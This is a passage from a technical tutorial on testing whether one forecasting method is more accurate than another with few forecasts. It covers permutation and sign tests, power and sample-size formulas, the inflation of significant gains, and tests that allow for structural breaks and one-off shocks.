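Döhrn's simulations cover 8 to 14 forecasts, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. He drew two series of normal errors, added a constant to one, and recorded how large the constant had to be for a one-sided test at the 5% level to reject 95% of the time. With eight forecasts and a standard deviation of 1, it was 1.40 for the DM test, 1.30 for a permutation test on squared errors and 1.20 for one on absolute errors. With 14 forecasts, the values were 1.10, 1.00 and 0.80. The permutation method accounts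 for only about 0.1 of the reduction in each case, and the rest comes from switching to absolute errors. All these constants are close to the errors' standard deviation or larger.

When no constant was added, Döhrn's DM test rejected 7.0% of the time on average, and the two permutation tests about 5%. The DM test's looser threshold should have helped it detect differences, but it still had the lowest power.

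Döhrn also applied the tests to real forecasts. For eight spring forecasts of German growth, 2011 to 2018, the European Commission's RMSE was 26% below the International Monetary Fund's. The permutation test on squared errors gave a two-sided p-value of 0.047 and the MDM test 0.121. But the Fund published its forecasts about 25 days earlier on average, and this pair was one of ten that Döhrn compared.

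The results are weaker for eleven December forecasts of US growth. Among 28 pairs of forecasters, the permutation test rejected once at the 10% level with squared errors and five times with absolute errors. Chance would produce about three rejections in each case, so the US data do not show that the forecasters differ in accuracy.

### Equal accuracy without exchangeable errors

Two methods can have the same expected squared error without having exchangeable errors. For example, one may miss by a moderate amount every month while the other is nearly perfect except for a rare large miss. Their loss differential then has a mean of zero but a skewed distribution, and a permutation test can reject too often.

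In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) compared machine-learning forecasters on a leaderboard of 28 datasets, where the independent units are datasets, not periods. They resampled the datasets to measure how often each test found a difference when there was none. At a nominal 5% level, on the geometric mean of scaled errors, the sign-flip test on dataset averages rejected 8.5% to 17.5% of the time, and the signed-rank test rejected 5.6% of the time. In 28 of the 45 pairs, a single dataset supplied more than half of the variance estimate. The signed-rank test limits the influence of such a dataset, but Sikder and Pillutla note that it does not test the leaderboard's mean. A post-break sample with one extreme quarter has the same weakness, and many such samples have fewer than 28 observations.

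Changes in relative accuracy also violate the null. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, note that random sign flips require an even stronger condition than equal expected accuracy in every period. If the challenger is better for a year and worse by the same amount for the next, the methods are equally accurate on average but not in any single period. In large samples this makes a two-sided test cautious, because the swings widen the reference distribution as extra noise would. The test is then unlikely to find a false winner but may miss a real one.

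### Overlapping forecasts

The 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely only if the signs are independent from one period to the next. Multi-step forecast errors in neighboring periods contain some of the same shocks, so the same method tends to win several periods in a row. Flipping each sign separately then treats one long run of wins as many independent wins.

Diebold and Lopez describe a remedy for h-step forecasts. The analyst splits the loss differentials into h series, each containing every h-th observation, tests each series at a level of 5%/h, and rejects if any of the tests does. For 24 forecasts made three months ahead, this gives three series of eight, and a sign test rejects only if one method has the lower loss in all eight periods of at least one series. At four months ahead, each series has six observations. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031, above the required 0.0125, so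 the sign test can never reject.

Luger replaces the h separate tests with one. He sums d_t within each series, takes the largest sum in absolute value, and compares it with the largest sums obtained after randomly flipping the signs of d_t. In one application, he compares two forecasts of Canada's three-month treasury bill rate over 60 months, using squared errors. The three series of 20 months have p-values of 0.046, 0.0015 and 0.82, and the combined test has a p-value of 0.002. An analyst who kept only one series, which Diebold and Lopez also allow, could have found a significant difference at the 5% level or none, depending on the starting month.

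Alternatively, the analyst can flip the signs of whole blocks of consecutive periods. *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2017) supplies the theory for such tests. The review *Randomization Inference* (2024) formally states the condition that the statistics must approach a distribution that the sign changes do not alter. Block averages can meet this condition if the blocks are long enough to be nearly independent.

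A short sample contains few blocks. Twenty-four forecasts in blocks of 6 make 4 blocks and 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, even if the challenger is more accurate in every period. The minimum falls to 0.063 with five blocks and 0.031 with six, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six. The Ibragimov-Müller test can reject with fewer because it assumes that the block averages are approximately normal.

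For the nine Bank of England forecasts, the p-value depends heavily on whether the signs are flipped separately or in blocks. Against the benchmark that always predicts 2%, flipping the nine signs separately gives 20 patterns out of 512 at least as extreme as the observed one, a p-value of 0.039. But these forecasts are four quarters ahead and overlap. Flipping the signs in three blocks of three gives a p-value of 0.50, and the smallest possible p-value with three blocks is 0.25.

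DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections for serial correlation on forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures and found that the conclusions depended on which one they used. They therefore recommend the plain sign test, with a clear statement that its null hypothesis is a series of independent fair coin tosses. They argue that a rejection caused by runs of wins is still useful because a method that won yesterday is likely to win tomorrow. That is reasonable when one method's advantage persists for a long time, but not when the runs come only from overlapping forecast horizons. Overlap correlates h-step errors only up to h − 1 periods apart. A forecaster who has just seen the latest outcome is choosing a method for a target h periods later, so overlap alone doesn't make the latest winner more likely to win again.

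### Replacing the MDM test or reporting both

A permutation test of the mean loss differential d̄ can replace the MDM test for one-step forecasts when n is below about 16 and the two methods are similar, such as two autoregressions or two professional forecasters. The errors of similar methods are plausibly exchangeable, and the test compares mean squared errors, as the relative RMSE does. Exchangeability is harder to defend when the benchmark is a random walk or a fixed number, and the permutation test is then better used as a check on the MDM result. If the loss differentials are also autocorrelated, both tests will reject too often.

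At horizons of two or three steps, Luger's split-sample test is a better choice than MDM if each series has at least eight observations. At longer horizons, the exact tests can rarely reject in a post-break sample, so the fixed-smoothing tests are the remaining option.

The sign and signed-rank tests should supplement the MDM test rather than replace it, since neither measures what the RMSE measures unless the loss differential is symmetric. Diebold and Lopez also consider distribution-free tests complementary to the standard ones. The win count is useful even without a p-value. If the challenger is closer in 10 of 12 months but has a relative RMSE of 1.03, its problem is large misses in the other two months, which the analyst can then examine.

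## How large an improvement a few dozen forecasts can detect

A better test uses a short sample more efficiently but cannot add information to it. Before running a test, an analyst should know how far below 1 the relative RMSE must be for the test to have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference.

### The ratio needed for significance

Ashley answered this by simulation. He generated a million pairs of error series with equal variances, computed the ratio of the two sample variances for each pair, and recorded the value that only 5% of the ratios exceeded. His errors have a mean of zero, so the variance ratio is an MSE ratio, and a larger observed ratio is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Converted to relative RMSE, his results show how low a challenger's ratio must be:

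| Forecast errors | Correlation between methods | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Fat-tailed | 0 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Fat-tailed | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
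| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Overlapping, as at h = 3 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

With 20 normally distributed errors from each method and no correlation between the two methods' errors, the challenger's RMSE must be at least 32% below the benchmark's for the improvement to be detected. If the correlation is 0.9, 16% is enough.

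The fat-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so very large misses are more common than with normal errors. Fat tails make significance much harder to reach when the two methods' errors are uncorrelated. They hardly matter at a correlation of 0.9, because in Ashley's design a large shock then affects both methods and largely cancels in the comparison. A large miss by only one method would not cancel.

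Autocorrelation raises the bar again. In the last row, each error depends on three consecutive shocks, much as three-month-ahead errors do.

Ashley concludes that a sample much smaller than 40 forecasts is unlikely to be enough, and that detecting a 20% improvement in MSE typically takes more than 100. He measures improvement as the MSE ratio minus one, so he calls a ratio of 1.45 a 45% reduction, although the smaller MSE is 31% below the larger. His 20% corresponds to a relative RMSE of about 0.91. In *A New Technique for Postsample Model Selection and Validation* (1997), Ashley had already warned that the five to twenty forecasts earlier studies typically set aside were too few for a 20% to 30% gain to be significant.

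One of Ashley's examples uses 96 quarterly forecasts of US stock price growth. A simple time-series model improved on a no-change forecast by 16% in MSE, and the DM test gave a p-value of 0.06. The model's 8% improvement on a constant-growth forecast had a p-value of 0.22. The errors had a correlation of 0.83, and in Ashley's simulations an improvement of 21% is needed for significance at that correlation.

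### The sample needed for 80% power

Ashley's values are thresholds for the observed ratio. If the challenger's true ratio is exactly at the threshold, the observed one will miss it about half the time. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026), which examines whether such models lose accuracy when they run at lower numerical precision, gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time:

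smallest detectable mean of d_t = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈) × s / √n.

Here, s is the standard deviation of the loss differential, and the two t values come from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first sets the significance threshold, and the second is the margin that raises the chance of detection from about 50% to 80%.

For 24 forecasts, the formula gives a smallest detectable MSE gap of 0.60 × s. In the earlier example with 24 one-step forecasts, s was 0.70 and the benchmark's MSE was 1.00, so the smallest detectable gap is 0.42. The challenger's MSE would have to be 0.58, a relative RMSE of 0.76. The relative RMSE in the example was 0.90.

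An analyst who has no forecasts yet can derive s from assumptions. Suppose both methods' errors are normal with a mean of zero and no autocorrelation. The benchmark's errors have variance 1, the challenger's have variance r², and the correlation between them is ρ, so r is the true relative RMSE. The mean of d_t is 1 − r². The square of a normal variable with variance v has variance 2v², and the squares of the two errors have covariance 2ρ²r². Therefore

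variance of d_t = 2 + 2r⁴ − 4ρ²r².

For 80% power, the mean of d_t must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Squaring and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (2 + 2r⁴ − 4ρ²r²) / (1 − r²)².

| True relative RMSE | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 580 | 310 |
| 0.90 | 720 | 270 | 150 | 85 |
| 0.80 | 171 | 72 | 46 | 31 |
| 0.70 | 75 | 37 | 27 | 22 |

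Most post-break samples are too short to detect a 10% reduction in RMSE reliably. With 24 forecasts, the power to detect it is about 13% at ρ = 0.8 and 32% at ρ = 0.95. For a 20% reduction, the power is 37% and 70%. With 12 forecasts, the power to detect a 10% reduction falls to 9% and 18%.

These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the variance of d_t as known. Fixed-smoothing tests have even less power at one step. Overlapping forecasts require a larger sample, since the required n grows in proportion to the long-run variance. In the earlier three-month-ahead example, the long-run variance was 2.2 times the ordinary variance, which would raise the requirement from 270 forecasts to about 600.

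### Why similar methods are easier to tell apart

The loss differential can be written as a product:

d_t = (e_b,t − e_c,t)(e_b,t + e_c,t).

The first factor is the gap between the two forecasts, because the outturn cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. If the forecasts are always close together, d_t is small in every period and its mean is easier to measure. For two methods of nearly equal accuracy, the variance of d_t is about 4(1 − ρ²), which is 1.44 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.39 at ρ = 0.95. Detecting the same difference in MSE therefore takes about a quarter as many forecasts at ρ = 0.95 as at ρ = 0.8.

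Two methods that forecast the same target usually make correlated errors. *Testing the tests*, a study of weather forecast verification, notes that this correlation can greatly affect a test's accuracy and power. In *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues propose a power analysis that accounts for correlated errors when skill is measured by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

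Weather centres are an extreme case, since they often compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself. According to *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, 60 forecasts are enough in such comparisons for a change of just over 1% in the quality of the five-day forecast to be significant. But a typical modification changes the scores by less than 0.5%, so even for these comparisons 60 forecasts are usually too few.

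Similar methods also tend to have similar RMSEs, which limits the benefit. Suppose the challenger already uses all the information in the benchmark's forecast, so that combining the two would not help. The benchmark's error is then the challenger's error plus an unrelated component, which implies ρ = r. The formula simplifies to

n = 15.7 × (1 + r²) / (1 − r²).

By this formula, about 310 forecasts are needed to detect a ratio of 0.95, 150 for 0.90 and 72 for 0.80. Solving it for r gives the smallest improvement that a sample can detect with 80% power, which is a ratio of about 0.82 with 80 forecasts, 0.71 with 48 and 0.46 with 24. The last value is rough because the normal approximation is poor when the gap is this large and the sample this small.

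The correlation can exceed r when both methods make the same mistake but the challenger's is smaller. This can happen after a break if both adjust slowly to a new mean and the challenger adjusts faster. The comparison then needs fewer forecasts, although such errors also persist from one period to the next, which increases the long-run variance.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

When power is 13%, a test fails to reject in 87% of the samples in which the challenger is truly 10% better. In the earlier example with 24 one-step forecasts, the MDM test gave a p-value of 0.21, and the 95% interval for the mean loss differential runs from −0.11 to 0.49. With the benchmark's MSE held at 1, this interval corresponds to a relative RMSE between 0.71 and 1.05, so the data are compatible with no gain and with a gain of 25%. To claim that two methods are equally accurate, an analyst needs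 an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter to the user.

Authors who recognise that a test has low power can still overstate what a non-significant result means. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with a naive forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 close will equal today's. Over 966 days, the MDM test finds no significant difference. The paper correctly attributes this to low power and warns against concluding that the methods are equally accurate, but then concludes that the networks add no forecasting value, at least none detectable in a sample of that size. That qualification is essential because the test alone cannot distinguish a useless model from one with a small advantage. The networks' slightly higher RMSE is better evidence against them than the p-value.

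### Why significant gains are exaggerated

When power is low, the improvements that reach significance also tend to be overestimates. With 24 forecasts, a true relative RMSE of 0.90 and ρ = 0.8, the true mean of d_t is 0.19 and the standard error of d̄ is 0.227. A result in the challenger's favour is significant at the 5% level only if d̄ exceeds 1.96 × 0.227 = 0.445, more than twice the true mean.

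Every significant estimate of the gain is therefore too large. These estimates average 0.56, about three times the true value. With the benchmark's MSE held at 1, this corresponds to a relative RMSE of 0.66, so a true 10% reduction in RMSE appears as a 34% reduction. About 2% of significant results favour the wrong method.

| n | ρ | Power | True mean of d_t | Average significant estimate | Apparent relative RMSE |
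|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.8 | 13% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 32% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 270 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

The calculation again treats the standard error as known, but the exaggeration would arise without that assumption. In a short sample, a modest gain reaches the significance threshold only when chance adds to it. If researchers publish only significant comparisons, readers see mostly inflated gains. A striking relative RMSE from two dozen forecasts therefore probably overstates the future gain, even when its p-value is below 5%.

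### When the forecaster simply has to choose

A forecaster who must pick one of two methods may do better without a test that misses most real improvements. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, also argues against using a test for this choice, but not mainly because of low power. Hypothesis testing protects a null hypothesis that deserves protection, such as a drug having no effect. Kunst argues that a forecaster has no such reason to protect the benchmark, because using a more sophisticated model has little downside. The null is also implausible, because two models are different approximations to a complicated economy and their expected losses would be exactly equal only by coincidence.

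He also regards the test as redundant. Out-of-sample evaluation already penalises complexity, because a model with too many parameters forecasts badly. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works similarly, subtracting a penalty for each parameter from a model's fit to past data. Requiring significance as well adds a further penalty and favours the simple benchmark. Costantini and Kunst show how large this effect could be in *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test* (2011). Choosing between two models by AIC is like running a test at a significance level of roughly 15%, and adding an independent 5% test would reduce that level to less than 1%. In practice the two decisions are related, so the true effect is smaller.

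The power formula supports part of the objection. With 24 forecasts, r = 0.90 and ρ = 0.8, a forecaster who picks the method with the lower RMSE chooses the better method in 80% of samples. A forecaster who keeps the benchmark unless the challenger's improvement is statistically significant adopts a better challenger in only 13% of samples.

Kunst tested the argument on simulated ARMA(1,1) series, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock. He compared forecasts from an autoregression, AR(1), which uses only the previous value, with forecasts from a moving-average model, which uses only the previous shock. He estimated each model on 100 observations and then used it to make ten one-step forecasts. Averaged over all the parameter values he tried, the DM test was inconclusive in about 90% of cases.

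Kunst's results on accuracy are less favourable to his argument. He compared forecasters who chose the model with the lower error with those who kept the autoregression unless a rival was significantly better. The second group generally forecast more accurately, because the autoregression was the most robust model. The same was true over most of the parameter range when the autoregressive coefficient drifted over time, although he judged the overall benefit small.

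*On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) reports a larger set of experiments. The forecaster compared two models on the second half of each series, chose one, and forecast the next observation. In one case, the data came from an ARMA(1,1) process and the choice was between AR(1) and ARMA(1,1). Adding a DM test with bootstrapped critical values helped in series of 50 observations if AR(1) was true or nearly true. With 100 observations, skipping the test was better for most parameter values.

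In other experiments the test helped more often. When the data came from a process more complex than either model, it improved accuracy in 34 of 48 settings with 100 observations and in 25 with 200. Two further experiments used processes fitted to real economies, with these average squared errors:

| Simulated series | Observations | Choose the lower MSE | Also require significance | Always use the autoregression |
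|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output growth (× 10⁻⁴) | 100 | 1.113 | 1.112 | 1.115 |
| US output growth (× 10⁻⁴) | 200 | 1.041 | 1.038 | 1.037 |
| UK inflation | 100 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
| UK inflation | 200 | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

Costantini and Kunst conclude that adding a test does not systematically improve accuracy. They describe its effect on the UK inflation forecasts as a deterioration, but the averages show a small improvement. For US output growth, the two rules won about equally often in series of 100 observations, a result they compare to tossing a coin.

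Requiring a significant test result before switching favors the benchmark, so it helps when challengers are rarely better. In the example with 24 forecasts, suppose a challenger's true RMSE is either 10% lower than the benchmark's or higher by the same proportion, and switching is free. Picking the method with the lower sample RMSE then gives a smaller expected squared error than requiring significance if the challenger has more than about a 27% chance of being the better method. Below that, requiring significance gives the smaller expected error.

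This supports Kunst when the two methods start on an equal footing, such as two autoregressions with different estimation windows. It supports using the test when the challenger is one of many complex models that have mostly failed to beat a simple benchmark, or when switching methods is expensive. The choice also depends on who has to be persuaded. *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) cites Costantini and Kunst's finding that the test favours simple benchmarks, and treats this as an advantage because it makes the test a conservative check on the new method the paper proposes.

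Kunst notes that using the test to choose between forecasts works better at a significance level of 10% or even 20% than at 5%. The higher level produces more false alarms but misses fewer real gains. This tradeoff is reasonable if both mistakes are equally serious.

### When rare events are the real sample

All these calculations assume that every period provides evidence about which method is better, which is not true for forecasts of extreme outcomes. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. The usual score for an interval is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

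Suppose one method's 90% intervals are 4 points wide and another's are 5 points wide, both centred on the same value. When the outcome falls inside both, the narrower interval scores better by 1, a difference the analyst knew beforehand. If the outcome is half a point outside the narrower interval, that interval's penalty is 10, and the wider interval scores better by 9. Only the misses show whether the narrower interval is too narrow, so Coelho treats their number as the effective sample size. If the 90% intervals are correct, 24 monthly forecasts produce 2.4 misses on average and have an 8% chance of producing none.

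The DM test handles such samples badly. With few misses, the steady advantage of the narrower interval dominates both the mean and the variance of d_t, and the test finds a significant difference in its favour. Coelho simulated 250 forecasts from two methods with equal expected scores. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the narrower interval should win 2.5% of the time. It won this percentage of the time:

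| Interval | Errors | Expected misses | DM | MDM | Weighted periodogram | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal | 69 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% | Normal | 24 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | Normal | 7 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 99% | Fat-tailed | 4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 6.4 |

The 1997 correction and the fixed-smoothing test barely help because they only correct the variance estimate. The problem is skewness, as one method has many small gains and a few large losses. The bootstrap-t test resamples the data to find critical values that reflect this skewness, and it largely removes the bias, except when there are about four misses. Coelho's DM test rejected at more than twice its nominal rate in every setting with fewer than 25 expected misses.

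Real data show the same pattern. Coelho compared forecasts of extreme losses on seven stock indices in 250-day windows, which typically contained nine days when the loss exceeded at least one forecast. When the DM test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the ranking on all other days contradicted it 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious model.

The theory does not cover squared errors, but the same count is useful when two point forecasts are almost identical in calm periods and differ only after large shocks. If 36 months contain two such shocks, they provide about two informative observations on how the methods differ, whatever the value of n in the formula.

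In *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, Bauer (2025) found that with up to two years of daily data, tests comparing forecasts of extreme losses had low power and could significantly favor the worse forecast. Reliable comparisons need several years of data, but Bauer warns that structural breaks may make such long samples problematic.

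## When relative accuracy changes over time

A forecaster with too few post-break forecasts can add the ones from before the break. The larger sample makes the average gap in accuracy less noisy, but the average then covers both regimes.

### Pooling two regimes

Suppose an analyst has 100 forecasts per method from before a break and 20 from after it, with these results:

| Period | n | Benchmark's MSE | Challenger's MSE | Relative RMSE | Mean of d_t |
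|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| After the break | 20 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 1.22 | −2.00 |
| Pooled | 120 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

The pooled ratio slightly favours the challenger, but it combines an old regime in which the challenger was much better with a new one in which it is much worse. For someone choosing a method today, the relevant figure is the new regime's ratio of 1.22.

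The pooled MSE ratio is an average of the two regimes' MSE ratios, weighted by the benchmark's total squared error in each regime, which is 100 before the break and 80 after. The 20 post-break periods therefore get 44% of the weight. The pooled ratio also depends on where the record starts. With 80 pre-break forecasts it would be exactly 1, and with fewer it would favour the benchmark, so an analyst who picks the start date after seeing the results can determine which forecast appears more accurate.

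The post-break ratio is noisy. If the two methods' errors are normal with a correlation of 0.8, the variance of d_t is 1.2 before the break and 42.6 after it. The post-break mean of −2.00 then has a standard error of 1.46 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.19. The pre-break mean is 4.5 standard errors from zero and the pooled mean only 0.3, so the only clearly significant difference comes from before the break.

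Pooling can still be worthwhile if the break changed the mean of d_t only a little. As an estimate of the post-break mean, the pooled average has a standard error of only 0.26, but its bias is five sixths of the change in the mean. In this example, the 20 post-break forecasts give the more accurate estimate if the mean changed by more than about 1.7, and it changed by 2.5. In practice the analyst doesn't know the size of the change, and has only the same 20 forecasts to estimate it from.

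Plotting the running total of d_t does not require such a decision. In the example, the total rises by 0.5 a period to 50, then falls by 2 a period to 10, so the reversal is obvious even though the final total is positive.

### Why the DM test rejects too rarely

The DM test measures every d_t against a single mean, d̄. In the example, the pre-break values lie 0.42 above d̄ on average and the post-break values 2.08 below it. Neighbouring periods nearly always belong to the same regime, so their deviations tend to have the same sign and a positive product. The sample autocovariances are therefore positive on average even if the loss differential has no autocorrelation within either regime.

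Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, derive the size of this effect. In large samples, a single shift adds the same amount to the autocovariance at every lag:

p(1 − p)Δ²,

where p is the share of periods before the break and Δ is the change in the mean. Here that is (5/6)(1/6)(2.5²) = 0.87. They call this low-frequency contamination, because the shift makes a series with short-lived correlation look like one whose correlation takes very long to die out.

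A change in relative accuracy inflates the long-run variance estimate more when the estimate includes more lags. With no lags, the estimate in the example rises on average from 8.1 to 9.0, which hardly matters. With Bartlett weights and M = 10, it rises to about 15.3 and the DM statistic shrinks by 27%.

This conflicts with the case for fixed-smoothing tests, which work best with a long bandwidth or only the lowest frequencies. Casini and colleagues expect a shift in the mean to affect these tests most. In one of their simulations, a predictor used by one of two models shifts for about 20 of 200 forecasts. As the shift grows, the rejection rates of DM tests with standard, fixed-b and equal-weighted cosine variance estimates eventually fall towards zero. An analyst can follow both pieces of advice by using fixed-smoothing tests only on samples that lie within one regime.

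The 40 nowcasts of US output growth discussed earlier, on which the standard and fixed-smoothing tests gave different results, may be an example. Shin and Schor suspected that the standard tests rejected too often, but the sample includes the financial crisis, so a temporary change in relative accuracy could also have inflated the long-run variance. Forty observations are too few to tell which explanation is right.

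Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, prove that the size of the DM test goes to zero in large samples when the two methods are equally accurate on average but the mean of d_t varies over time. They keep the numerator, √n × d̄, and change only the variance estimate. It uses each period's deviation from a local mean, which is a weighted average of nearby loss differentials, instead of the deviation from d̄.

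They simulated loss differentials whose mean moves smoothly from −a to a halfway through the sample, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. At a nominal 5%, the tests rejected the true null of equal average accuracy this often:

| a | DM, n = 75 | Local means, n = 75 | DM, n = 300 | Local means, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
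| 0.3 | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

A test that rejects a true null too rarely also misses real differences. In another design, one method is better by a fixed amount for three quarters of the sample and worse by the same amount for the rest. With 75 forecasts, the DM test's power barely rises above 5%, even when that amount equals the standard deviation of the noise. The version with local means has much higher power.

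The remedy also changes results on real data. Harvey and colleagues compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts of UK house price growth from a model based on rents with those from an autoregression, over 132 quarters. With absolute errors, the remedy lowered the one-sided p-value in favour of the autoregression from 0.211 to 0.036. The two tests mostly agreed in a comparison of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with an autoregression over 152 quarters of US output growth, because relative accuracy varied less.

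This test has two problems in a short post-break sample. The smallest n that Harvey and colleagues simulated was 75, and even at that size the test rejected 8.3% of the time when d_t followed an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5. With 24 forecasts, their rule for the width of the local average gives a standard deviation of 1.7 periods, so each observation gets nearly a quarter of the weight in its own local mean.

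The null hypothesis is also an obstacle because it concerns average accuracy over the whole sample. In the two-regime example, the test checks whether the average of 0.08 differs from zero. Even a correct result would not help someone choose a method for the new regime.

### A gain confined to a few periods

A challenger can also be much better for only a month or a quarter, and the DM test can then hardly detect the gain. If one loss differential of size S is much larger than all the others, the mean is about S/n, and so is its standard error, because that one value accounts for nearly all the variance. The statistic is therefore close to 1 however large S is, and never reaches 1.96.

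A large gain in a single month can make a steady gain statistically insignificant. Suppose d_t has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7 over 23 months, which gives an MDM statistic of 3.4 for one-step forecasts. In the 24th month, the challenger avoids a very large error and d_t is 20. Its average gain rises from 0.50 to 1.31, but the statistic drops to 1.6 and is no longer significant.

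Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, compared nowcasts of US nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that always predicts zero growth. Over the 80 quarters to the end of 2019, the survey's relative RMSE was 0.472 and the DM statistic was 5.76 in its favour. Adding the first three quarters of 2020, when the survey tracked the pandemic slump well, improved the ratio to 0.396 but lowered the statistic to 1.75, below the critical value of 2.25.

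Their simulations include samples of 40 forecasts, with independent noise of standard deviation 1.34. These are the rejection rates at a nominal 5% (the fluctuation test is explained below):

| Steady gain | Extra gain in one period | DM, M = 6 | Fluctuation test | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 26 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 52 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
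| 0 | 5.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The last two columns are the alternatives that Iacone and colleagues propose. The S test, which Andrews introduced in 2003, suits a shock whose date the analyst knows in advance. It rejects if the squared deviation of the suspect period's d_t from the mean is larger than 95% of the squared deviations in normal periods. The MAX procedure suits a shock at an unknown date. It splits the sample into a training period and a monitoring period, and signals a change if the largest d_t² in the monitoring period exceeds the largest in the training period.

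The S test and MAX can both work on a few dozen forecasts because neither estimates a long-run variance for a single suspect period, but both still need enough normal periods. If nothing has changed, a new observation has a 5% chance of being the largest of 20, so an S test at the 5% level needs at least 19 normal periods. The false-alarm rate of MAX is the monitoring period's share of the sample, which was 3 in 83, or 3.6%, for the GDP nowcasts. With 24 forecasts, it is 4.2% for one monitored period and 12.5% for three.

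For a shock lasting several periods, the S test can also weight the observations to allow for autocorrelation. Andrews estimated the weights from the whole sample. With those weights, the test failed to detect even the pandemic, because the shock inflated the variance estimate used in the weights. Iacone and colleagues recommend estimating the weights from the pre-shock sample or leaving them out.

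These tests detect that a period was unusual, but they don't show that a method was better in it. They assume that d_t has constant variance. As shown earlier, a large shock that affects both methods equally can make one loss differential many times its normal size, and that alone could cause either test to reject.

### Tests that search for a change

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) looks for a difference in accuracy that lasts for part of the sample. The analyst slides a window of k periods along the loss differentials, computes

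F = √k × (mean of d_t in the window) / ω̂

at each position, and takes the largest absolute value. The estimate ω̂ comes from the full sample. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy in every period. Because the test takes the largest of many statistics, its 5% critical value is well above 1.96. It is 3.39 for a window of a tenth of the sample and 3.01 for a window of three tenths.

In the two-regime example, the test would usually not reject its null hypothesis. For a 12-period window entirely after the break, the test statistic is √12 × 2/3.0 = 2.3 on average. For a 36-period window before the break, it is 1.0 on average, because the volatile post-break periods make ω̂ far too large for the calm pre-break periods.

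Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, object that the power Giacomini and Rossi reported came from treating the loss differentials as uncorrelated. Once ω̂ includes autocovariances, a larger change in accuracy also inflates ω̂. In one design, the fluctuation test with a window of 0.7 of the sample detected the change at most 37% of the time, however large the change was. But leaving out autocovariances can make the tests reject a true null too often. With an autocorrelation of 0.75 and only two lags, all the tests they considered did so nearly 70% of the time.

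Their alternative is to test for a break in the mean of d_t. The sup-Wald test splits the series at each date except those in the first and last 15% of the sample. For each split, it computes how much using two means instead of one reduces the sum of squared deviations, and divides this by a long-run variance that allows for the break. It then takes the largest result. The UDmax test allows up to five breaks, and in their simulations its power rose steadily to 1 as the change grew.

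The null hypothesis of both tests is that relative accuracy is constant, which is true even if a challenger is always better by the same amount. Martins and Perron therefore suggest that if the first test finds no change, the analyst should test whether the constant difference is zero. This second test rejects a true null in just under 5% of samples, so they see no size problem. But the first test also rejects a true null in 5% of samples, so the chance of a false finding in at least one step is close to 10%.

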